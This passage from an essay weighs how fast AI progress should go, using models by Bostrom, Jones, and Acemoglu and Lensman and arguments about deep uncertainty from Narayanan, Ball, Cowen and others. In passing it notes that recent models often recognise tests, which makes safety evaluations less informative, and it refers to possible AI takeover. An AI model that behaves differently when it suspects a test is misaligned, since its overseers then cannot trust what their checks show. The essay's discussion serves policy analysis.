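or immediately if this is negative. The table gives some of the results in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

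| Yearly reduction in the remaining risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Wait 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | Wait 8 months | Wait 9.4 years | Wait 13.8 years |
| 50% | Wait 7 months | Wait 2.6 years | Wait 3.9 years | Wait 4.6 years |
| 90% | Wait 8 months | Wait 1.3 years | Wait 1.7 years | Wait 1.9 years |

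Faster safety research doesn't always justify a longer wait. If researchers can remove nine-tenths of the risk in a year, they soon finish most of the work, so waiting longer adds little. If they can remove only a hundredth of it in a year, most people would die of something else before the delay made much difference.

Bostrom's results depend heavily on his death rate. To give people an average of 40 more years of life, he assumes that 2.5% die each year, which is more than three times the actual rate. Most living people are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now, so fewer of them would die during a short delay than his model implies. With a 10% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best choice under his formula is to launch immediately. With a death rate of 0.75% instead, the best wait is nearly five years, or around four after allowing for everyone now alive getting older.

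### Discounting and better lives

Bostrom also varies how much people value the distant future, better lives and certainty. Each can change the result completely. Take a 50% risk that falls by only 1% a year, for which the basic model favours launching immediately:

- If people discount the future by 3% a year, they should wait 29 years. The 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of 33, while the 40 years they are risking shrink only to 18.
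- If they discount by 3% but life after the launch is also twice as good, they should launch immediately. Every year of waiting now postpones something much better than ordinary life.
- If they are also moderately risk-averse, so that each extra year of life matters less the more years they already have, they should wait 4.4 years.

Discounting can therefore favour going slower or faster. It makes people less willing to risk the life they have for the chance of living centuries longer, but also less willing to wait for a better life. Someone who favours speed because they discount the future needs to explain why the second effect is larger.

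### Faster first, slower later

The basic model assumes that safety research is equally productive throughout. Bostrom thinks researchers would learn much faster once they could study the actual system, at least for a while. In one of his scenarios, a system capable of becoming superintelligence is five years away, and research removes 10% of the risk a year until then. Once the system exists, the rate rises to 70% a year for about four months, then falls to 25% for the next year, 10% for the five years after that, and finally 2%.

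A person who could control both stages would often want to hurry through the first and pause in the second. If the starting risk is 20%, it is best to skip the five years and then pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than planned. At 50%, the best launch is still about 11 months early. The best launch is later than planned only at higher risks, such as 80%, where the delay is three years.

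At moderate risk, this scenario favours fast progress until the system exists, then close to none for a year or so. A half-speed setting instead slows progress beforehand. The argument for going fast first relies on the burst of progress that Bostrom expects once researchers can study the finished system. If they learn no faster from it than from its predecessors, there is no reason to rush to it.

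Bostrom also models a pause during which people test the system and launch it sooner if it keeps passing. In this simple model, a system with a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe fails 30% of the time. Actual tests may be less informative, since recent models often identify their situation as a possible test. A person who expects this problem to get worse has less reason to trust a plan to hurry now and rely on tests later.

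### Whose life expectancy?

Individuals can differ widely from the average. If the risk from AI is 10%, a 20-year-old with a 0.07% chance of dying in the next year should accept a one-year delay if it lowers that risk by at least 0.06 percentage points. An 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying should accept the delay only if it lowers the risk by at least 4.7 points. On these assumptions, self-interest alone would lead most 20-year-olds to want a slower setting and most 80-year-olds a faster one.

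Bostrom argues that giving priority to people who are badly off is another reason for speed. The old and sick have less time to wait, and the poor have less to lose and more to gain. One reply is that someone who has reached 70 has already had a full life, so their claim is weaker than a child's. Bostrom thinks this confuses old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds were willing to give up at most a month of their remaining year for excellent health.

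People also care about more than their own lives. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, the researcher Jan Kulveit objected that the calculation leaves out most people's wish for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he was working out the implications of one moral view and didn't endorse it as the whole truth. He also thought that concern for elderly parents might offset concern for children, which favours waiting.

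Nothing similar offsets concern for later generations, and even a little of it makes the best wait much longer. Another reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations by launching later than was best for themselves. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait about 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

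Several readers thought Bostrom was wrong to treat death as the worst outcome, since a small group might use AI to enslave everyone else. If a catastrophe were as much worse than death as success would be better than death, each percentage point of risk removed in the one-year model would be worth twice as much. The threshold at a 10% risk would then fall from 0.7 points to 0.3.

Life expectancy is also a poor guide to what people should accept. If an offer would kill 97% of humanity and give the other 3% another 1,400 years each, life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42, but hardly anyone would think it right to agree. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he is 65. Someone who shares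 his fear could accept Bostrom's method and still turn the dial down, because waiting comes out better in the model when the risk is high and research can reduce it.

### How much risk is economic growth worth?

Longer lives are only one possible benefit of AI. The economist Charles Jones studied how much risk of extinction people should accept in order to become richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by g, which he sets at 10%, but has a chance δ of ending humanity. After T years of use, expected welfare is proportional to

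e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)),

where c₀ is present consumption and u is the benefit people get from what they consume. The first part is the chance of surviving, and the second is how well off the survivors are.

People should keep using AI until v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, reaches g/δ. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption is about $40,000 per person, so v is roughly 6. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which v already exceeds, so people should stop immediately. If δ is 1%, g/δ is 10, and they should continue until they are rich enough for v to reach 10.

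How long people should use AI depends on their risk aversion, which economists often measure with a number called γ. The higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption is an equal improvement, however rich people already are. They should then use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. When γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

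The difference is so large because, when γ is 2, consumption can raise the value of life only up to a limit. In Jones's units, a year of life in the United States is worth 6 today and could never be worth more than 7, even with infinite wealth. Risking all 6 units to gain at most 1 more makes sense only if the risk is small.

In a second model, people face a single risk of extinction when they adopt AI, and adopt it if

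(1 − δ) × welfare with AI > welfare without AI.

The table gives the highest risk they should accept. In the columns with longer lives, AI also cuts the annual death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
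| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

For people with γ of 2 or 3, longer lives justify far more risk than even infinite wealth. Extra years lose value more slowly than extra possessions do, and people can compare those years directly with the years they might lose. Someone who expects AI to make people rich but not to cure many diseases should therefore be much more cautious than someone who expects the reverse.

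Lower discounting can strengthen the case for either slower or faster progress. When γ is 2 and AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, Jones finds that the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because people have a more valuable future to lose. When AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises from 30% to 91%.

The 91% figure is questionable because Jones holds the birth rate constant. A lower death rate therefore makes the population grow faster forever, and with so little discounting, the extra people account for most of the calculated benefit. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, he finds that doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of at most 50%.

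In Jones's models, waiting doesn't make AI any safer, which is their main weakness for choosing a setting. He acknowledges that it may be best to delay AI while the risk can still be lowered. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* (2024) adds pauses and investment in safety. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind his results on pauses. With the error corrected, a pause was best in some cases.

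Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse because nobody would be left to rebuild, so they should accept less risk than his table suggests. On the other hand, his figure of 6 comes from a rich country. Poor people have more to gain from extra consumption, so they may reasonably accept more risk.

### Waiting to find out

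Delay can help even if nobody makes AI safer, because people may learn how dangerous it is. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector, such as education or banking, chooses when to switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology improves faster, but it may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors that have adopted it will be unable to switch back. For example, a school system might be unable to give up chatbots after learning that they harm students.

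A sector should switch when

this year's gain > μ × λ × η × the loss if a disaster happens.

Here μ is the current probability that the technology has disastrous uses, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster arrives if such uses exist, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The loss includes future damage and the output that the old technology would have produced. Each year without a disaster lowers μ, so more sectors should switch.

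In their example, μ starts at 20%, λ is 5% a year and η is 50%. The old technology's output grows by 2% a year and the new one's by 2.6%. A disaster would do damage worth one to five times the new technology's output. After 20 years without a disaster, μ has fallen to about 8%, but by their formula only about 3% of sectors should have switched to the new technology. After 40 years, μ is about 3% and more than three-quarters of sectors should have switched. The last sectors switch soon afterwards.

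If the new technology improves faster, at 3.8% a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower because, in the model, a more capable technology also does more damage. Rapid growth also means that most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, sectors should instead adopt a faster-growing technology sooner.

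In the model, companies left to themselves adopt AI too early, because they don't pay for all the harm they might cause. But the model is about adoption, not capabilities, so someone could accept the whole argument and still leave the dial unchanged if governments were able to keep AI out of the riskiest sectors until they knew more. If governments can't do this, a slower setting is a crude substitute, since it also delays AI that would be safe to use.

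The most doubtful assumption is that people learn about disasters at the same rate no matter how few sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use might teach people more, in which case some sectors should experiment sooner. Their figures for growth and damage are also only illustrative. Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, modelled a similar problem and found that making companies pay for harm afterwards often works better than restricting a technology in advance. Such liability could work better for harmful chatbots in schools, but a company can't compensate anyone for human extinction.

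### Inputs that change the setting

Adding three of the missing considerations to the one-year model makes it possible to see which of them matter most. Let V be the number of years people can expect to live after AI goes well, q how many times better each of those years is than a year of ordinary life, and ρ the yearly discount rate. For a short delay, going slower is worthwhile if

r > (d + ρ)(1 − p) − (1/V + ρ) / q.

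The last part is the value of the year that people spend waiting, which the first model treated as nothing.

Suppose a person who doesn't discount the future believes that a year's delay would lower a 10% risk by 0.5 percentage points, that 0.75% of people die each year, and that AI would let everyone live another 1,400 years of ordinary quality. The threshold is 0.60 points, so they should turn the dial up. Each row of the table changes only the assumptions listed in it.

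| Change | Reduction needed | Best direction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 points | Faster |
| A year's delay lowers the risk by 0.7 points | 0.60 points | Slower |
| The risk is 30% | 0.45 points | Slower |
| Ordinary medicine cuts deaths by a third | 0.38 points | Slower |
| People live 200 years after AI, not 1,400 | 0.18 points | Slower |
| People discount the future by 3% a year | 0.30 points | Slower |
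| People discount by 3%, and life after AI is twice as good | 1.84 points | Faster |
| Other dangers add 0.2% a year to the death rate | 0.78 points | Faster |

The row on ordinary medicine covers another complaint from Bostrom's readers, that he treats superintelligence as almost the only way to live much longer. If existing AI and human researchers could find treatments for ageing, people could wait for superintelligence without giving up the chance of a much longer life. This would be a good reason to speed up the use of current models in medicine while slowing work on more powerful ones.

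The row on a 200-year life is the most unexpected. Although 200 years is still much longer than anyone lives now, reducing the benefit to that length makes a small improvement in safety enough to justify a year's delay. The delay means the average person loses 0.75% of those years, multiplied by the 90% chance that AI would have gone well, which is about 1.35 years. But everyone also gets one more year of ordinary life before taking the risk, so the net loss is only about a third of a year.

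## The objection that nobody can know the answer

Models of life expectancy and economic growth need probabilities before they can recommend a setting, and some critics think nobody is entitled to any. Their argument has four steps:

1. To choose a setting, a person has to judge which of two whole futures would be better, one in which they turn the dial and one in which they don't.
2. Nobody has good evidence about what either future would contain.
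3. Without such evidence, nobody can justify a judgement about which is better.
4. So people should refuse to choose a setting.

The argument is about epistemic access, the ability to know or reasonably estimate whether a claim is true. Deciding what to hold fixed in the counterfactual would not resolve it, because two people could agree exactly on what stays the same if AI progress ran at half speed and still have no idea what would follow.

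People accept step 2 for different reasons. The future may be too new to imagine, the relevant knowledge may be scattered and soon out of date, or radical technologies may always have effects that nobody can foresee.

### A future too new to imagine

In a conversation with Cotra, Narayanan refused to discuss a world of companies run entirely by AI because he thought it was too far ahead for people to reason about usefully, as electricity and computers were in the 1760s. Such a limit would be a problem for anyone comparing the distant results of two dial settings, though he wasn't talking about a dial.

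He has some historical support. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the historian Henry Adams used the growth of coal mining in 1904 as the basis for a general law of accelerating technology. Adams later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. He was right to expect enormous change, but nobody in 1909 could have used his law to predict computers or decide what to do about them.

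However, people can foresee a technology's early effects without foreseeing later ones. In 1768, hand spinners in Lancashire smashed James Hargreaves's spinning jennies because they feared for their income.

Cotra replied that Narayanan was asking when AI would take over every last job, which depends on the most cautious adopters, such as those in medicine and law. Her own question was where the first explosive consequences might appear, and those may come long before AI has taken over every job.

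The difficulty of predicting the far future is also less of a problem for a short slowdown, if Narayanan is right about the pace of change. He expects AI to transform the economy gradually, over decades. In that case, people can foresee most of what happens before 2032 well enough to reason about it as they do about other policies. If he is wrong and companies run by AI arrive in three years, people know much less about what is coming, but they have a stronger reason to want more time before it comes.

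Narayanan also argued against acting without warning signs. If people can't point to something measurable that shows a danger approaching, he said, their case has the same structure as a demand for costly preparations because aliens might land tomorrow. Cotra suggested looking at whether AI systems inside AI companies were leading teams, deciding what to buy and moving large sums of money. Narayanan said that if outsiders could see this happening, it would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views. METR's study of Anthropic in October 2026 was a step in this direction, although it estimated how much AI was speeding up research, not how much authority the company had given to AI.

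Narayanan is best known for arguing, with the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, that AI is comparable to electricity and the internet, a view they set out in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) puts a warning that normal "doesn't mean mundane or predictable" at the top of its list of common confusions. Narayanan and Kapoor still think people should try to foresee AI's effects. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) announced a research organisation and called for evidence about AI's progress and effects, including the prospects of AI that improves itself, which suggests they think such evidence can be found.

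### Knowledge that is scattered or out of date

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that an economy depends on knowledge scattered among millions of people, who each understand their own work and circumstances. No planner could gather it all, but prices let people benefit from what others know. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises and people use less of it, though few of them know why. Hayek's argument is a challenge to anyone choosing a speed for AI, because the value of a better model in 2029 depends on what millions of nurses, engineers and shopkeepers would do with it.

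In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball mentions Hayek and says he wants to rely on prices and lawsuits before passing new laws. He also says he has what the philosopher Michael Oakeshott called a disposition to be conservative, especially about what governments do. But his main worry is that knowledge about AI goes out of date. Every law about AI contains assumptions about what AI is, and he expects AI itself to overturn them.

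Ball's example is the European Union's AI Act. Lawmakers wrote most of it before ChatGPT, when a typical AI system did one job, such as predicting whether a bank's customer would repay a loan. The Act therefore emphasizes "consequential decisions". That makes sense for an insurer whose system only recommends whether to accept an applicant. But the same insurer might now use one language model in ten thousand ways, and it is hard to say where the consequential decision begins and ends. Ball says the new models made the framework obsolete in about three years.

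This objection doesn't apply to a dial, which has no wording to go out of date. Ball's distrust of his own forecasts is more relevant. In *Dean Ball on how AI is a huge deal*, an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin (2025) asked Ball why he opposed most AI regulation when he had such serious concerns about the future. Ball answered that even if he were "emperor of the world" he wouldn't do some of the things he suspects might be necessary, because he doesn't trust his intuitions enough. An emperor could pass any law he wanted, so Ball's doubt is about whether he knows the right thing to do, and someone with a magic dial could share it.

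Ball thinks the effects of a technology on society are much harder to predict than its abilities. When the iPhone appeared in 2007, anyone could see that people would soon carry a web browser in their pocket, but hardly anyone could have predicted Uber. As for AI's abilities, Ball put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or higher, and he thought AI could solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, without a new kind of architecture. Less than a year later, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof found with the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). Although the dial controls AI's abilities, the choice of setting depends mostly on their effects, and Ball has less trust in forecasts of those.

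He told Wiblin that he would bet his own money on a vision of the future that he was 60 or 70% confident in, but wouldn't recommend a policy that affects many people on that basis. Whether this is too cautious depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose someone is 65% confident that a slower setting would be better. Turning the dial down has a positive expected value unless the harm from being wrong is more than 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.9, times the benefit from being right. Someone who insists on 90% confidence is treating a mistake as nine times as important as a success. That could be reasonable for a permanent law, but it's harder to defend for a dial that they can turn back next year.

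Wiblin compared Ball's caution to that of a doctor who recommends extra tests to a patient but wouldn't bother with them in the patient's place. Most patients would prefer the doctor's real opinion to one that is easier to defend. He also pointed out that AI is changing so fast that people who wait for a clear view of a danger may never get one.

Ball does think governments should sometimes act early. One case is quantum computing, because mathematicians already know that a large enough quantum computer would break today's encryption. Another is catastrophic risk from AI, which he thinks markets and lawsuits handle badly. He opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024, but supported a milder one in 2025 after OpenAI's first reasoning model led him to think AI was about to improve quickly. New evidence changed his mind within about a month, so his uncertainty didn't stop him from forming opinions.

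### Radical uncertainty

In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen argues more broadly that nobody is good at predicting even the medium-term results of a radical technology. People who saw the first printing presses couldn't have foreseen the scientific revolution, the wars of religion or Mao's Red Book. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, under which every specific scenario, including human extinction, is unlikely.

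Cowen more or less answers the dial question, although a radical agnostic might naturally refuse it. He considers whether to slow AI down and concludes that "we should take the plunge". He thinks the calm of recent decades is ending anyway, so people can't choose to preserve it and should at least get the benefits of AI in exchange for the upheaval. He also expects the good to outweigh the bad considerably, but that is a medium-term forecast about a radical technology, and he argues that nobody is good at making those.

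Some of his other reasons for going ahead concern the United States' lead over China, which a dial that slows every country equally wouldn't threaten in the same way. He also thinks AI could help with other threats to humanity's existence, but to count that as a reason for going ahead, he would have to compare AI's dangers with those it would reduce, which a radical agnostic can't easily do.

The blogger Scott Alexander accuses Cowen of reasoning that because nobody knows what will happen, it will be fine. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, he imagines that astronomers have spotted an alien starship a hundred miles long on its way to Earth. Nobody would know what to expect, but few people would conclude that they had nothing to worry about. People have little reason to prepare for the aliens in Narayanan's example, because nobody has seen any sign of them. In both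 examples, it matters whether there is evidence of something approaching, even if nobody knows what it will do.

Alexander considers three ways to rescue Cowen's argument, one of which relies on the historical record. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have appeared since the beginning of agriculture, and none has killed everyone, so the next one probably won't either. But Alexander says that more intelligent human species have repeatedly replaced less intelligent ones, so the record looks terrible if AI is counted as a species. The species record is rough, but there is no neutral way to decide whether AI belongs with inventions or with species. The results also depend on the starting date. Ball told Wiblin that farming may have left people shorter and less healthy than hunter-gatherers for a very long time, though he said historians dispute this.

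Another defence is to estimate the chance of extinction by counting possible futures, but the result depends on how many futures a person thinks of. If humanity dies out in one of a hundred futures, this method puts the chance at 1%, and inventing another hundred harmless futures lowers it to 0.5%. A third possible defence is that people should ignore a danger until somebody proves it exists. Alexander recalls that early in the COVID pandemic, doctors said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, when nobody had yet studied the question.

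He is less convincing about what to do instead. He says that a person who knows nothing about a statement, such as "bloxors are greeblic", should give it a 50% chance. But if the question is whether bloxors are greeblic, florbic or plain, the same reasoning gives each answer a one-in-three chance, although nobody has learned anything about bloxors. This is the same problem that Alexander found with counting futures. Ignorance alone doesn't determine a probability, so the critics are right to ask where the numbers come from.

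Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty that people can't put a probability on. *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* suggests that the argument over Cowen's essay is partly about how much Knightian uncertainty is justified. That would explain why neither side persuades the other with facts about AI. Fisher and Severini similarly think that the wider debate over whether AI will transform society depends on people's beliefs about history and their tolerance for being wrong, and that technical experts have no special authority to settle either.

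### Cluelessness

Philosophers have argued about the same problem for actions in general. James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) describes a hypothetical bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman on a whim. This seems good, but Adolf Hitler turns out to be her distant descendant. Almost any act affects who meets whom and when, and therefore which people are born later. These effects can spread for as long as there are people, so anyone can foresee only a tiny part of an act's consequences. Turning the dial would change the lives of billions of people and soon lead to an entirely different population.

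One reply is that the unforeseeable effects cancel out. The bandit had no reason to think the woman's descendants were more likely to include a tyrant than a great doctor, so he could decide based only on what he knew. Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) accepts this reply when people have no evidence either way about the hidden effects, a situation she calls simple cluelessness. The dial's effect on which children are born is an example. Nobody has reason to expect children born at half speed to be kinder or crueller than those born at the baseline, so that effect shouldn't influence the choice.

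Greaves thinks other cases are harder. In cases of complex cluelessness, people have some reason to think one act will have much better indirect effects, some reason to think the same of the other, and no clear way to weigh these reasons. In one of her examples from charity, saving children's lives may also change the size of a population, which could be good or bad for later generations. Similarly, a slower dial setting would give safety researchers more time, but it might also lead to a sudden jump when the slowdown ended, or let a more dangerous government catch up in chips. These effects don't cancel out just because they point in different directions, and someone who can't weigh them has a serious reason to doubt their answer.

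Lenman presented his argument as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. He didn't think it showed that people have no reason to do anything. Someone who is clueless about the dial's total effects may have other reasons for choosing a setting. They might turn the dial down because they think it wrong to expose billions of people to a danger that most haven't accepted, or refuse to turn it down because they think it wrong to keep a cure from people who would otherwise have had it.

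Cluelessness about distant effects also applies to many decisions that people make with confidence. A vaccination programme changes who will live in the 23rd century just as surely as the dial does, so anyone who refuses the dial question because its distant effects are unknowable would need to explain why they support vaccination. They could say that the foreseeable benefits of vaccines are large and undisputed, while those of a slower or faster dial are neither. But then their objection is that the dial's foreseeable effects are closely balanced, and more evidence could change that.

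### Using a range of probabilities

A person who can't justify a single probability can use a range instead. Philosophers call such ranges imprecise probabilities. One common rule is to reject a dial setting only if another setting is better on every probability in the range.

Suppose the baseline has a 90% chance of leading to a future worth 100 points, and half speed reduces the value of that future to 97. Half speed is better if it raises the chance of the good future to at least 92.8%. If a person can say only that the chance at half speed would be between 88% and 96%, half speed is worth between 85.4 and 93.1 points, compared with 90 for the baseline, so the rule permits either setting. If new evidence narrows the range to between 93% and 96%, half speed is worth at least 90.2 points, and the person should turn the dial down even though they still don't know the exact probability.

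People can also be very uncertain about how dangerous AI is and still have a clear answer. Suppose the chance of a good future at the baseline could be anything from 50% to 90%, but half speed would halve the danger on every estimate. The table shows the value of each setting.

| Chance of a good future at the baseline | Unchanged | Half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 points | 72.8 points |
| 70% | 70 points | 82.5 points |
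| 90% | 90 points | 92.2 points |

Half speed is better in every row, even though the two columns overlap a great deal, and it would be better for any danger above about 6%. To choose a setting, people only have to know something about the difference between the futures. That is sometimes easier than knowing what each future would be like, which the argument for refusing the question assumes is necessary. Here the hard part would be showing that half speed removes half of the danger.

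Ranges also have problems, because nobody has a precise way to decide how wide they should be. Choosing too narrow a range implies knowledge that people don't have, but a wide enough range makes every setting of the dial permissible. A person who starts by treating every possible probability as reasonable may never learn anything, because however much evidence they gather, some estimates in the range will barely change. Someone who ends up with no answer should therefore check whether they chose the range because of the evidence or because they wanted to avoid the question.

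### How experts judge what might have happened

In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock describes asking specialists how the history of the Soviet Union and other countries might have gone differently. One claim they judged was that Soviet communism would have become milder decades earlier if the party had removed Stalin around 1930. Nobody can rerun the 1930s to test it, and the specialists' answers tended to follow their politics. Those on the left found the claim more plausible than those on the right.

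Tetlock also asked specialists to suppose that researchers had found documents in the Kremlin's archives relevant to claims like this one. He varied which side the documents supported and how careful the researchers had been. The specialists found more fault with the research when its conclusions contradicted their views. People who argue about a slower setting should expect to do the same. Someone who dislikes regulation will probably examine the evidence for a compute overhang less critically than the evidence that a slowdown would help safety research.

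In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and the political scientist Richard Ned Lebow reported a different mistake. They asked experts to look back at the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and estimate, for successive points in it, the chance that it would end at least as peacefully as it did and the chance that it would end more violently. These should add up to 100%. Some experts also divided the violent endings into types, such as fighting that stayed in the Caribbean and fighting that spread, or conventional and nuclear war. Thinking about each type separately made violence seem more likely, and the probabilities then added up to more than 100%.

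The same mistake is easy to make with the dial question. Suppose a person thinks there is a 10% chance that half speed would make things worse. If a friend asks about each cause separately, the person might give 6% to a sudden jump in 2032, 5% to safety funders losing interest and 4% to a dangerous government catching up. If no two of these could happen together, the total would be 15%, although the person has learned nothing.

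This gives some support to Cowen's complaint that the longer people discuss AI's dangers, the more pessimistic they become. But a person who lists cures for cancer, dementia and heart disease separately may exaggerate AI's benefits in the same way. A sensible precaution is to list good and bad outcomes in equal detail for each setting, and check that their probabilities add up to 100% within that setting.

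Experts also have a poor record of predicting the actual future. For the main study in his book, Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from 284 experts over about two decades. On average, the forecasts were less accurate than simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue. In later forecasting tournaments, he and his colleagues found volunteers who did much better, but most of the questions were about the next year or so. This is an equally good reason to distrust anyone who is certain what the world would be like in 2040 at half speed and anyone who is certain that the baseline will turn out well.

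### Leaving the dial alone is also a choice

Someone who hears the dial question in conversation can reasonably say they don't know, but a person with a hand on the dial can't avoid choosing, because doing nothing leaves AI progress at its baseline pace. If they can't compare the futures that different settings would lead to, they have no reason to think the baseline is better than any other setting.

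We can test whether somebody is really clueless by asking if they would let a coin decide between half speed and double speed. Most people would object. Some would object because they think one setting is much worse than the other, so they do have an opinion about the pace of AI. Others might think both settings are worse than the baseline, and under the reversal test they would need to explain why.

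A third group might object because they don't want to be responsible for the result. If they turn the dial and people die, they caused those deaths, whereas deaths at the baseline would have happened without them. Many people think it is worse to cause harm than to allow it. This can justify leaving the dial alone, but it is a moral reason that doesn't depend on ignorance. A person who holds this view would have to leave the dial alone even if they were fairly sure that a different setting would prevent slightly more deaths than it caused.

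### Settings that people can undo

A setting is more attractive if it can be reversed, and this may favour slower progress for someone who has no idea whether AI should be faster or slower. Suppose they think either direction has a 50% chance of improving the world by 5 points over five years and a 50% chance of making it worse by 5. They will find out which after one year. If they turn the dial down and this is a mistake, they can reverse it after losing 1 point, so the expected value is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 1 = 2. If they turn it up and the extra capabilities do lasting damage, they lose all 5 points, so the expected value is 0.5 × 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 0.

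The example assumes that it is easier to recover from a slowdown than from a speed-up. For capabilities, this is mostly true. A year at half speed puts AI six months behind, and six months at double speed would make up the difference. But developers who have learned how to build a dangerous system will still know how after the dial is turned down. Some of the harm from a slowdown is also irreversible, because some people will die while they wait for treatments. Someone who thinks that these deaths outweigh any likely damage from faster AI should swap the slowdown and the speed-up in the example.

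People also disagree about whether AI progress would recover after a real halt. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks there is little risk that it would stay stopped for an extremely long time. She compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who doesn't want the fire put out in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, later generations won't forget about it.

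The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) disagrees in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, arguing that investment drives AI progress in the short run and depends on momentum. A pause would therefore probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period when money and interest disappear. After that, only the gradual improvement of chips would move AI forward. The post also argues that never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

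These predictions are partly compatible, because an AI winter could last 15 years without being permanent. Someone who cares about the next million years would consider that a short delay, but it would be a disaster for a 70-year-old who hopes for a cure. The worry is weaker for the dial than for a real pause, since a person who saw investment collapse could turn the dial up to compensate. In the half-speed case, though, nobody can change the setting until 2032. Someone who chooses "slower" because they are uncertain should prefer a shorter slowdown, or one they can cancel.

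They could also choose a rule instead of a fixed speed. *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) describes pacing as going faster when people are comfortable with security and resilience, and slower when more acceleration would overwhelm institutions. A person who adopted this rule would have to recognise an overwhelmed institution early enough for a slower setting to help, but wouldn't have to predict in 2027 how well governments will be coping in 2030.

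### A direction without an exact speed

A person with partial evidence may know which way to turn the dial without knowing how far. A driver in thick fog doesn't know the exact safest speed, but can still tell that 70 miles per hour is too fast. Many people who want to slow AI are in a similar position. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concluded in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. One of his reasons was how fast AI had advanced since the summer.

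Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, agrees with Amodei that AI should slow down. Both could turn the dial down a little now, but they disagree about how far to turn it. Amodei thinks that stopping or pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland, who works on AI forecasting, wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown.

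Someone who has evidence only about small changes should choose a small change, because a large one could have effects that a small one doesn't. For example, halving the speed of AI progress might cause funders to stop supporting safety researchers, while slowing it by 5% wouldn't.

Even attempts to estimate an effect precisely tend to be most useful for showing its direction. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving AI companies' computing power away from capabilities research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. The true figure might be four months or three years, but it is hard to see how taking away most of the computing power for this research would speed it up. Whether the delay would help is a separate question, and they think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI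 takeover.

People can also agree on what to do even when their forecasts differ widely. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo discussed whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. They agreed that either figure was high enough for civilisation to need a sensible plan, though this is a weaker agreement than one about how fast AI should progress.

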